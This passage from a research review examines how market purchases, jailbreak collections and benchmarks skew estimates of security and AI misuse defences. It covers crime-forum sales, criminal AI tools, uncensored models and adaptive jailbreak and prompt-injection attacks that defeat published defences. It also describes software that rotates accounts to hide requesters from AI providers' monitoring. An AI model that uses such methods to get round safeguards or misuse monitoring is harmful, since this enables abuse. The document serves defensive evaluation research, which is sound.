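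The range of goods on sale matters as much as how well the market runs. Van Wegberg and colleagues divided the main kinds of profit-making cybercrime into 13 components and looked for each in about 44,000 listings. They found ten on sale, but even a keyword search found no listings for the other three: malicious JavaScript, code that tampers with banking websites, and customer support for scams. Services for turning stolen accounts into money brought in about $7.9 million of the ten components' roughly $8.5 million in revenue. Exploits brought in $17,603 over the whole period, and malware less than $58,000.

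The FBI estimated that ransomware took in over $1 billion in 2016 alone. Van Wegberg and colleagues argue that if anyone could assemble a ransomware business from parts sold on anonymous online markets, profits like that should have drawn in newcomers and made sales of the parts grow much faster than they did. They infer that some critical part is still hard to buy. However, their data cover mostly English-language markets and leave out subscriptions and partnership schemes, which suit other channels better, so some of the missing trade may have happened elsewhere.

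The most recent evidence comes from the trade in crypters, which are programs that disguise malicious software so that antivirus products miss it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) analysed 491 discussion threads about crypters on exploit.in, a large Russian-language forum, from January 2020 to August 2025. One service run by an automated bot, which advertised itself as among the most affordable, charged from $5 per file or $109 a month. A more professional service cost $3,000 a month, and a version reserved for a single customer was advertised at $8,000 to $12,000 a month.

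These are asking prices, but they suggest that some of the services on the market are still good. The forum has escrow (a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied), and moderators demand deposits from sellers. Some sellers offer free trials, and some promise to replace a file if antivirus products detect it within a few days. Experienced members still thought that most crypter sellers were cheats or did poor work. The forum evidently has both competent and useless services, and a researcher who buys at random will get many useless ones.

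Some customers had given up on buying and advertised for a developer to work only for them, at salaries mostly between $5,000 and $15,000 a month, because they found the public services too slow, too unreliable or too widely shared. This is Herley and Florêncio's second tier forming openly in a market with working rules. It suggests that the demand for exclusivity now causes much of the split between tiers that they attributed to cheating.

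Exclusive goods are hard to sample even when the researcher can afford them. If a seller makes a version solely for a researcher, no criminal will ever use it. The purchase shows what the seller can do for $10,000 a month, but not what the seller's other customers received.

### How private methods become products

Owners eventually sell some of the attacks they have kept private. As an attack ages, defenders learn to recognise it and rivals find it for themselves, so the owner has less to lose by selling. Its sale price can fall less than the owner's earnings from using it privately, because many buyers go after easier targets. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers need zero-days to attack organisations that keep their software up to date, while older flaws still work against the rest.

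Suppose an attack earns its owner $10,000 in the first month and 20% less in each month after that. After t months, the remaining earnings are 50,000 × 0.8ᵗ dollars. Suppose also that the owner could at any time sell copies to many small buyers for a total of $10,000, which would end the private earnings. The owner should sell after eight months, when the remaining earnings have dropped to about $8,400. If one such attack appears every month, eight are in private use and not for sale at any time.

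A defence tested on purchased attacks is then being tested on attacks that are at least eight months old. Its developers may have already studied these attacks, or even trained the defence on them. The measured detection rate can be accurate for these older attacks but too high for the ones skilled groups are using now.

Faster decay shortens the delay before a sale. If monthly earnings fell by 40% instead of 20%, the owner would sell after two months, and only two methods would be private at a time. There are signs that decay is speeding up. ForkLog reports that quicker updates from Apple and Google have shortened the life of phone exploits, and Ellis argues that AI is reducing the time available to both attackers and defenders. But owners who expect an attack to stop working soon may instead use it as heavily as they can and never sell it. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, D'Antoine (2026)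 calls the future of the exploit trade in the age of AI one of the most hotly debated topics in the business, and it is too early to say which effect will be larger.

The forum studies contain only individual cases of attacks moving from private use to public sale. One crypter seller on exploit.in rented out a tool for $200 a week and later offered its complete source code for $2,000, so any buyer could start a rival service. The spyware advertised in 2022, if genuine, was a government tool that a thief was trying to sell to criminals. According to Herley and Florêncio, people who have tried spamming or phishing and made no money may find it easier to sell the service to others who haven't yet learned that it is unprofitable.

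Forums also lose skilled sellers to private work. Jeannot and colleagues found crypter developers using the forum to look for a job, and customers offering exclusive contracts. When the two sides agree, a capable seller stops serving the public, and the next sample bought there is a little worse.

Waiting for private attacks to surface therefore only partly solves the problem, and old forum records won't contain everything that researchers missed. Campobasso and colleagues found that three of the forums they studied had hidden the accounts of some convicted members, and that five appeared to have deleted posts. On one forum, five of the nine hidden accounts belonged to members of Infraud, a large card-fraud organisation, and another to the administrator of Darkode, a criminal marketplace that the police had shut down. A researcher searching that forum in the normal way would not have found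 the hidden accounts.

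## What researchers found when they bought or tracked attacks on sale

Researchers can partly check the economic arguments by buying what is on sale and comparing it with the attacks a platform detects. This usually requires help from the company under attack, as Twitter provided in 2012.

### 121,027 Twitter accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Spammers use such accounts to post links to scams and malware. The researchers found the merchants through search engines, criminal forums and freelance sites such as Fiverr, and did not claim to have found them all. The merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders, most within a day. At the median price of 4 cents an account, the 121,027 accounts they bought would have cost about $4,800.

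Some merchants cheated. Eight tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicates as new accounts, and one offered the same 1,000 accounts three times. About 6% of the accounts were sold to a second buyer after Thomas and colleagues had paid for them. But most merchants delivered. Unlike a seller of jailbreaks, a merchant who sells an account doesn't give away the method for making more, so merchants had little reason to hold back their best accounts.

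Twitter's existing defences missed most of these accounts because the company mostly suspended accounts for what they did, such as posting spam links, and the purchased accounts were idle. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that merchants had not resold to spammers. It suspended 57% of those from Fiverr and 5% of those from merchants with their own websites. A researcher who had bought only from Fiverr would have reported a detection rate about seven times the overall one, based on sellers who produced very few of the accounts in circulation.

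Thomas and colleagues then used the purchases to build a classifier, a program that sorts accounts into fraudulent and legitimate:

1. They grouped each merchant's accounts by the structure of their names and email addresses. One merchant, for instance, made screen names from a first name, three random letters and three digits.
2. They dropped groups of fewer than ten accounts and turned each remaining group into a pattern.
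3. They added signs of automatic registration, such as skipped steps in the sign-up process or a form completed within a second.
4. They ran the patterns over every account registered in the previous year, and several million matched.

Thomas and colleagues measured false alarms by drawing 200 random accounts that matched each merchant's pattern and checking them by hand. Precision was 99.99%. Recall was harder to measure because nobody had a list of all the fraudulent accounts on Twitter, so they ran the classifier on the accounts they had bought. It caught 95% of them, with rates for individual merchants ranging from 71% to 100%. The accounts it missed belonged to groups too small to form a pattern.

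The researchers therefore got the 95% figure from the same accounts they used to build the classifier. They also built patterns from earlier purchases only. For one merchant, two purchases were enough to recognise everything it sold later. Several others changed their registration methods around October and January, so patterns from before those dates worked less well.

Thomas and colleagues stated that their recall figure covered only the merchants they had studied. Those merchants had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam in typical months, and 60% at the peak. If that share is the coverage of the sample, the worst-case bound for the classifier's detection rate on all flagged accounts is very wide:

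| Merchants' share of flagged accounts | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 99% |
| 60% | 57% | 97% |

Judging from the purchases alone, the detection rate in a typical month could have been almost anything between about 10% and 99%. Twitter's records show that it was near the bottom of that range. Thomas and colleagues credited an account to the merchants when it matched one of their patterns, so the 10–20% is also roughly the share of flagged accounts that the classifier caught. They had designed the classifier to find the accounts of 27 merchants, so the low rate isn't a failure. But anyone who took the 95% as a detection rate for Twitter spam in general would have been wrong by at least 75 percentage points.

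Even the flagged accounts are not a random sample of spam accounts. Twitter flagged accounts that behaved like spammers, so the list omits idle accounts that have not yet been sold and spammers careful enough to escape notice. The classifier found many fraudulent accounts that Twitter had not flagged. Its detection rate on all spam accounts, flagged or not, is unknown.

Testing a defence on purchased accounts can also make it look worse than it is. Half of the merchants' internet addresses were used to register fewer than ten accounts each, compared with 73% of legitimate users' addresses and 26% of other spammers' addresses. A defence that looks for many registrations from one address would therefore catch a smaller share of the purchased accounts than of other spammers' accounts. Professional merchants may be better at avoiding detection than spammers who register their own accounts. However,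 Twitter had already caught the other spammers in this comparison, and they may have been unusually careless.

At the end of the study, Twitter suspended the accounts that the classifier had identified. Thomas and colleagues immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended when they arrived. One merchant wrote that the same thing had happened to all the sellers, and another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts, and 54% of those were already suspended.

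The merchants may have replaced their stock in those two weeks without learning to beat the classifier, because Twitter had run it only on past registrations and had not yet built it into the sign-up process. The replacements were newer. Before the suspensions, the accounts on sale had been in stock for a median of 31 days, and one merchant's for 323 days. A researcher who buys such old stock is testing a defence on methods from a month to almost a year earlier.

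### Hired attacks on invented victims

Researchers can inspect an account after buying it, but to study a hired attack they must also supply a target. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues invented 34 victims for *Hack for Hire*, a 2019 study done with Google's cooperation. They then tried to hire 27 services, which advertised in English, Russian or Chinese, to break into the victims' email accounts. Each victim had a Gmail account filled with altered emails from the energy company Enron, a website, a Facebook profile, and a colleague or spouse whom an attacker could impersonate. The Gmail accounts also had two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent by text message as well as the password.

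Ten services never replied. Nine turned the job down, and some said they no longer attacked Gmail, although they still advertised it. Three were scams, including one that asked for money to decrypt a password it claimed to have found. Only five services attacked anyone, and three of those logged in to an account.

The share of competent sellers depends on whether the silent ones are counted. Three competent services are 11% of the 27 contacted, but 38% of the eight that accepted the job. A service that doesn't reply may have closed, or it may be run by a competent seller who distrusts strangers. If most of the silent services are run by such sellers, the researchers hired from the worse part of the market.

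Using decoy victims let Mirian and colleagues tell a failed attack from no attack, whereas an ordinary buyer learns only whether a password arrives. Google logged every attempt to sign in, and a script recorded activity inside each mailbox. One seller demanded full payment in advance, then said that two-factor authentication had stopped him and asked for more money, but the logs showed that he had never tried to sign in.

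They could also watch attackers adapt. Four of the five services sent phishing emails, about ten to each victim over up to 25 days, and the fifth sent malware. Gmail's spam filter stopped the malware email, but each of the four phishing services got at least one message into an inbox. One service began with a fake login page that asked only for the password. When two-factor authentication blocked it, the service asked the buyer for the victim's phone number and sent new emails linking to a page that also asked for the code. That page worked, so testing a defence against only the first email would have missed the successful attack.

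The decoys also helped identify real victims. The three services that got in used identical automated tools to sign in, which had not changed between purchases eight months apart. Google made a signature from the traces these tools left and used it to search its records. It found 372 accounts that the three services had targeted between March and October 2018, an average of 13 a week. A few purchases had therefore exposed work done for other customers, which buying exclusive goods normally does not do.

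The real cases are also better evidence about the defence. On the decoy accounts, the researchers sometimes typed the text-message code into the attacker's page themselves, so an attacker's success depended partly on them. Among the real accounts, the attackers produced a valid code for only 34%. The count of 372 is a minimum, because someone who ignored the phishing email would not appear in Google's login records. It also excludes services that never replied or that used different tools. The study could not test attackers who rely on old passwords from leaked databases, because invented people have none.

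Posted prices did not reliably indicate what an attack on a defended account would cost. The service that learned to ask for the code had advertised $123 and ended up charging $383. Someone who sampled only the attacks available at the advertised price would have ended up with easier targets.

### AI tools for criminals

Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, similarly studied AI tools sold to criminals, in the first year any were for sale. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. The other 198 items in their collection of 212 were free chatbots they found by searching Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

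They obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by paying and two as free samples. One seller refused to sell after they asked how well his product performed, apparently suspecting that they were researchers. Three others took their money and delivered nothing, including the seller of WormGPT, the most notorious of the 14, even though its cryptocurrency addresses received about $28,000 in two months. The nine services are 64% of those on sale, but their share of sales may have been much smaller.

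Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services the same 31 requests, taken from sellers' advertisements, and repeated each request three times. They counted how often the code compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a program, and how often the phishing emails were readable and got past a spam filter.

| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Emails that were readable and passed the filter |
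|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | 67% | 25% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 27% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% |

Price had no clear link to quality across the nine services. Nine services with different billing terms are too few for a proper test, but we would expect this result if buyers could not judge quality. A researcher with a fixed budget could have bought a year of BadGPT for $1,440 and concluded that AI tools for criminals hardly worked.

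Code that compiles may not work as an attack either. The services wrote 50 exploits for two known flaws in the program VICIdial, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Two security professionals examined 30 samples of code that had compiled and got past antivirus products, and found that four did nothing malicious. Counting those four as missed attacks would have made the antivirus products look worse than they were.

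In one of their experiments, 83 people judged a mixture of emails and websites. The participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by these AI tools, against 69% of phishing emails written before such tools existed. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. A company that tested its staff only on material from these tools would have overestimated their ability to spot phishing. However, the experiment left out senders' addresses and links, which people normally use to spot phishing. The older emails and websites also came from collections of known phishing, so somebody had already recognised them.

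The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the services ran on GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models, with or without a jailbreak. By March 2024 only four of the nine services were still accessible, and three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models behind them. A collection of attack tools can go out of date within months even if no defence improves.

Some of those services relied on uncensored models, which answer harmful requests because their safeguards were removed or never added. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. They could not test every model there, so they collected 17,104 likely candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". They then trained a program to classify each candidate by its description and the models it was derived from, assuming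 that a model derived from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too.

The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of them on 55 harmful requests, and the models answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for a group of 22 censored models. These rates measure willingness to answer, so they can't be compared with the share of code that compiled in the 2024 study. The figure of 11,598 overstates the variety of models, since about three-quarters were compressed versions, mostly of other uncensored models.

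By comparison, the 2025 study found little on three forums, where only 32 of 16,106 listings were about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications built on such models. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for paid services such as WormGPT. People who follow those instructions don't need to buy from anyone, so a sample of goods on sale will also miss their attacks. The lemons argument explains why the most valuable attacks are missing from a market, but some attacks are missing because they cost almost nothing to make.

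Other people get access to models directly from AI companies, without paying. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that takes the free access a company offers through its website or app and lets any other program use it, usually against the company's terms. They excluded software that relied only on paid subscriptions. They bought nothing, because all 513 projects in their collection are public on GitHub. The projects draw on 64 AI services in total, most often the websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

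This software is not necessarily an attack, and many users may only want free answers. It matters for misuse defences because it can hide who is asking. An AI company that bans accounts for malicious requests sees only the account that passes a request on, and that account may serve many people. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes from these projects to the AI services, and on 304 of them the software could choose or rotate among several accounts. In April 2026 the maintainer of one project complained that operators were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using his software to relay other people's requests, so cheap accounts were being used to run another business, as they had been on Twitter in 2012.

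Hou and colleagues classified the projects by reading their code with the help of an AI model. The code shows what a project is written to do, but a project can stop working when an AI company changes its website. Of the 199 projects the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of their creation, 55% received no further changes in that time, so some of the 513 projects have probably stopped working.

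The study includes a useful check on its own coverage. The screening process selected 510 of 5,032 candidate projects, and the researchers confirmed 507 by hand. They also examined 100 randomly chosen rejects and found two that belonged in the collection. If those 100 are typical of the roughly 4,500 rejects, the screening missed about 90 projects and found about 85% of those it should have. With only two such cases the estimate is rough, and anything from about 60% to 98% is plausible. The check also can't detect projects that the original search never returned or that their owners keep private. Researchers who buy attacks can seldom make even this rough an estimate, because they have no list of the attacks they failed to find.

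### Where the black market is the best guide

The best evidence in favour of market samples comes from research on software flaws. Companies can't fix every known flaw at once, so they want to know which ones attackers will use. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared three lists that might help:

- The US National Vulnerability Database had 49,599 known flaws.
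- Exploit-DB, a public collection, had 8,122 flaws for which somebody had published code demonstrating an attack.
- A list that the researchers had compiled themselves had 114 flaws used in more than 90 exploit kits. These are ready-made websites, sold or rented to criminals, that attack the computers of people who visit them.

As evidence of what attackers really used, the study took 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded as exploited by viruses and network attacks. About 76% of the flaws in exploit kits were among them. The share was 4% for flaws in Exploit-DB but not in a kit, and 2% for the rest of the national database.

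The gap is huge, but it could have a dull explanation. Exploit-DB might contain many flaws in obscure programs that Symantec had no commercial reason to watch. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control design from medicine. To study whether smoking causes lung cancer, doctors start with people who have the disease, the cases. They then find people who don't have it but are otherwise similar, the controls, and compare how many in each group smoked. Adapted to software flaws, the method was:

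1. Treat the flaws in Symantec's records as the cases.
2. Note the cases' other characteristics. The main analysis used the damage that an exploit can do to the confidentiality and integrity of data.
3. Draw a random sample from each of the three lists, choosing flaws whose characteristics also appear among the cases.
4. Divide each sample by severity score, an industry rating from 0 to 10. Flaws with a score of 6 or more count as medium or high, and the rest as low.
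5. Count how many flaws in each group Symantec had recorded in attacks.
6. Repeat the draw 400 times and report the median result.

The design is looser than the medical one because each sample contains both exploited and unexploited flaws. It still rules out the possibility that flaws in exploit kits are attacked more often only because they do more damage.

| List | Exploited, medium or high severity | Exploited, low severity | Difference |
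|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 76 of 93 (82%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 62 points |
| Exploit-DB | 104 of 878 (12%) | 3 of 235 (1%) | 11 points |
| National database | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1%) | 4 points |

About four in five severe flaws in exploit kits were used in attacks, compared with one in twenty severe flaws in the national database. Presence in a criminal product was a much better guide to whether a flaw would be used than either severity or published attack code.

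The 62-point difference is less certain than it looks, because only ten flaws in the kits had low scores. Allodi and Massacci report no margin of error for it only because the list was so short that every draw picked the same flaws. The 82% is based on more cases, but it would be too high if Symantec paid special attention to flaws in well-known kits.

The researchers noted how different this was from the trade in stolen cards, where the goods were often worthless. Part of the reason may be that criminals usually rent exploit kits. The owner keeps the code on a server, and customers send victims to it, so the owner can serve many customers without giving any of them a copy. The owner therefore loses much less by offering a good attack to others, and has less reason to keep it private.

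Most of the flaws in the kits were used in real attacks, but the kits contained only 78 of the 1,277 flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use, or 6%, while Exploit-DB contained 393 of them. Flaws in the kits may have accounted for a far larger share of attack attempts, since criminals use kits to attack large numbers of people. Symantec's records can't settle this, because they show only whether attackers used a flaw, not how often.

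In a later study, *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian-language forum where criminals traded such exploits. There he could read seven years of advertisements and discussions. After excluding sellers the forum had banned or reported as cheats, he found 89 exploits on offer in 38 packages, covering 57 flaws. Prices ran from $150 to $8,000. Symantec had recorded large-scale attacks for 84% of the entries in his data, close to the figure for severe flaws in the earlier study.

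Allodi also found that exploits discussed more on the forum were more likely to turn up in real attacks, and that a high price made large-scale use less likely. A tester who buys one of everything gives a rarely used $8,000 exploit the same weight as a cheap, widely used one. To estimate the share of attempts that a defence stops, the tester should give more weight to the cheap and popular exploits.

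Going by the average dates in Allodi's data, a flaw had been public for about a year and a half when an exploit for it appeared on the forum, though the delay was getting shorter. His search would miss most zero-days, because he searched for flaws' numbers in the public catalogue, and a flaw normally has no number until somebody reports it. He chose this method because sellers in a trial sample of forum posts identified most exploits by those numbers. The trial sample contained one advertisement for a zero-day, with no sign that anyone had bought it. Allodi says that the forum did not focus on zero-days and that his study does not cover them.

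Both studies support using market samples to test defences against mass attacks. Someone who wants to infect thousands of computers needs a cheap exploit that works on many machines, and can get one from a kit. A large security company will probably notice an attack with so many victims.

An attacker interested in one company can build an exploit for that purpose and has good reason not to share it, so antivirus companies may never see it. For this reason, Allodi and Massacci warn that their conclusion does not extend to targeted attacks. Their comparison of the kits with Symantec's records could not have shown whether targeted attackers use private exploits, because targeted attacks tend to be missing from both.

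## How jailbreak collections skew estimates of misuse defences

Criminals pay to rent exploit kits, which is some evidence that the kits work. Jailbreak collections lack this kind of evidence. Most contain attacks that somebody gave away or that researchers made themselves, and nobody knows how many of these attacks criminals use.

### How people make the collections

The oldest method is to copy jailbreaks from forums and websites where people share prompts. Shen and colleagues had collected 1,405 this way by the end of 2023, and *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) still uses them as one of its sources. They are outdated as a test of current models because developers have had about three years to train against them. They also never represented all jailbreaks, since people who need their jailbreaks to keep working have good reason not to post them.

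*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, merged datasets from 48 sources into JailbreakDB. It contained 445,752 jailbreak prompts and was the largest public collection when it appeared. Some methods can appear far more often than others in large collections, because a program can turn one idea into thousands of prompts. JailbreakDB labels each prompt with its source, so testers can at least report a separate rate for each source.

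Chat logs come closer to what ordinary users do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. About 90% came from two large collections of general conversations. The rest included logs from two events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. Creo and colleagues used programs to score the messages for toxic language. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

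On almost every measure, these attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation. Creo and colleagues conclude that everyday users are stuck at a certain level and that jailbreaking has a practical ceiling. But someone who politely asks for help with a weapon may use no toxic words, and the sorting rule would then count a successful jailbreak as normal conversation. The sorting may therefore have removed the most careful attackers from the sample. It would also count plain abuse as an attempted jailbreak. Anyone planning a serious crime also has reason to avoid a chat service that publishes its logs. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only what users tried during the study period, and that more skilled people might exceed the ceiling.

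Benchmarks often copy attacks from research papers. This leaves out attacks that their inventors would rather use than publish, and old, simple tricks that no journal would print but that criminals may still use. *SoK* (2026), a survey, compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaking and found that many covered only a narrow range of attacks and a small set of models.

Researchers can also have one language model write attacks on another. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) collected 1,030 successful attacks this way in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 664 of them against models with an added defence. They chose Mistral 7B, a small open model, as the attacker because it refused such work less often than the models under attack. The collection contains only attacks that Mistral 7B could generate, and a stronger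 model or a patient human might find others.

A jailbreak collection that contains only successful attacks can also make a defence look worse than it is. A new defence that resembles the ones already beaten will do badly on these attacks, even if it would stop most of the same attacker's attempts. To estimate how often attacks succeed, a tester needs the failed attempts as well.

Contests draw on human ingenuity, and the two described in the first section together produced tens of thousands of successful attacks. Like bounties, contests attract people who are willing to hand over what they find.

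### A benchmark of known attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a test in October 2026 that avoids several of these problems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how they built it:

1. They ran about 12,000 prompts from an existing safety benchmark on 12 models. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two models, and gave preference to those that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, or 264 in all.
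2. They took 12 known attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, covering eight categories of technique. They tried several settings of each attack on three models and kept the most effective. They later dropped one attack because the automatic grader could not handle it, which left eleven.
3. They selected the most-downloaded open-weight chat models (models whose files anyone can download) from one hosting company's catalogue, with no more than one per developer in each of two size classes. Eight of the ten they selected completed the test.
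4. They gave each model the 264 prompts in plain form, and then again with the attacks applied. Every attack was a single message, with no second try.
5. A group of AI models graded the answers. In most categories an answer was unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it.

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. The rise was steepest for requests that models usually refuse. The rate went from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. The starting figures are imprecise, since 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192, but the tenfold increase for violent crime is too large to be chance. However, the selection of prompts favoured requests that most models refuse, which leave an attack more room to raise the rate of unsafe answers, so the prompts are not a random sample of harmful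 requests.

The average also combines very different results from different models. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average gap close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations that their results can't distinguish between. The models may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the grader may have missed unsafe answers in unusual formats. The models may also have recognised the attacks and refused because of how the requests looked, regardless of what they asked for. If so, the improvement on these eleven attacks may provide no protection against an attack that looks different.

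### From known attacks to unknown ones

When a known attack works, the model has a weakness that anyone who reads the literature can exploit. A low success rate is harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues say that they test known techniques and do not develop new ones, yet they describe a resilient system as one that seldom gives harmful answers "even in response to emerging jailbreaks". If "emerging" means new, their test can't show that a system is resilient in this sense.

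Their results illustrate how much these estimates depend on which attacks people have published. The two most effective categories of attack produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time. Four others did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, compared with 11.08% for plain requests. If researchers had known only those four, they would have measured an increase of less than four percentage points over plain requests and might have concluded that jailbreaks hardly mattered. Today's literature may still lack a category as effective as the top two.

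Success rates can vary even more between individual attacks than between categories. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that most of 28 jailbreaks almost never passed a deployed filter, while the strongest nearly always did, reducing the model's capability only slightly. An average over such a collection mainly reflects how many weak attacks its compilers included.

MLCommons keeps the identity of its attacks secret so that developers can't train their models on the test. This is a sensible precaution against memorisation, but developers can still read the papers that the attacks came from, and secrecy doesn't broaden the range of attacks the test covers.

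Developers can get some evidence about unknown attacks by leaving whole categories of attack out of a defence's training and then testing the defence on them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that these held-out attacks show whether a defence generalises across a declared range. A filter that is trained on seven categories and also stops an eighth has generalised beyond its training, but whether it will stop a ninth depends on how much that category differs from the earlier ones. Attackers keep looking until something gets through, so the ninth is likely to differ more from the others than a randomly chosen category would. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* also considers it necessary to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence.

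### Attackers who can adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences developed by others, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads. They tuned automated attacks to the defences and held a contest with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

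Bayoumi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in November 2026 on two modest-sized open models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. In the fixed test, the model received one prepared prompt for each request. In the adaptive test, Mistral 7B wrote its own prompts, read the replies and had up to ten tries. The strongest defence added protective instructions to every prompt and had the model review its own answer before releasing it.

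| Study | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two methods of adding instructions to the prompt | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Qwen with no added defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Qwen told to treat the user's message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
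| Bayoumi and colleagues | Qwen with the strongest defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

On Llama, the other model in the November study, the increases were smaller, in one case only 8 points.

Most of the increase in that study came from trying again. The success rate of Mistral's first attempts was within 7 percentage points of the fixed prompts' rate, and it climbed over the later attempts. When the researchers hid the replies and told Mistral only that it had failed, it still got past the strongest defence on 41 of 100 requests. Learning from the replies therefore added little, at least for an attacker this weak.

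Part of the gap is therefore just the difference between the single-try rate and the cumulative rate. If each of ten independent tries had a 9.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on 64% of the requests. The actual figure was 45%, so some requests must be much harder to get answered than others.

Repetition can't so easily explain a jump from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their automated attacks used a filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. Against a defence called MELON, the automated attack's success rate also rose from 76% without knowledge of how MELON worked to 95% with full knowledge. An outsider could get that knowledge from the paper that introduced MELON.

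An adaptive test is still only a sample of what attackers can do. On a selection of defences and tasks, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one program, and real criminals have the same advantage. A developer who had run only the automated attack would have found many weaknesses but still reported too low an attack success rate.

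Prompt-injection research in 2026 has found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence and averaged these rates. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so 41.8% is probably higher than the rate across all cases. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks.

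Fixed tests can also mislead a buyer who only wants to know which defence is better. In the November study, the fixed and adaptive tests ranked two defences in opposite orders on Llama. The two were only one point apart in the fixed test, or three requests out of 300, which weakens this evidence. The combined defence came first in every test, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of safe questions that look dangerous, Llama refused 25.6% instead of 8.0%.

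Researchers disagree about how to interpret the original near-zero figures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also attacked published defences adaptively, says that its tests were harder than the original ones and that its results do not correct the earlier papers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more bluntly that the fixed benchmarks did not measure what people thought they measured. The two positions are compatible, because a rate of 2% can be accurate for one list of attacks even though readers are wrong to treat it as a forecast.

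*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds a caution about newer defences that restrict what an AI agent may do, regardless of the instructions it has read. Nobody has yet run independent adaptive tests on these defences as a group, and no result shows that they would fail as the older ones did.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately ignored how much effort it took, so the 96% figure does not predict how ordinary attackers would fare. They still think filters are worth having, because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

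### Graders who count useless answers

Lax grading produces the opposite error. If the grader counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, the defence looks worse than it is.

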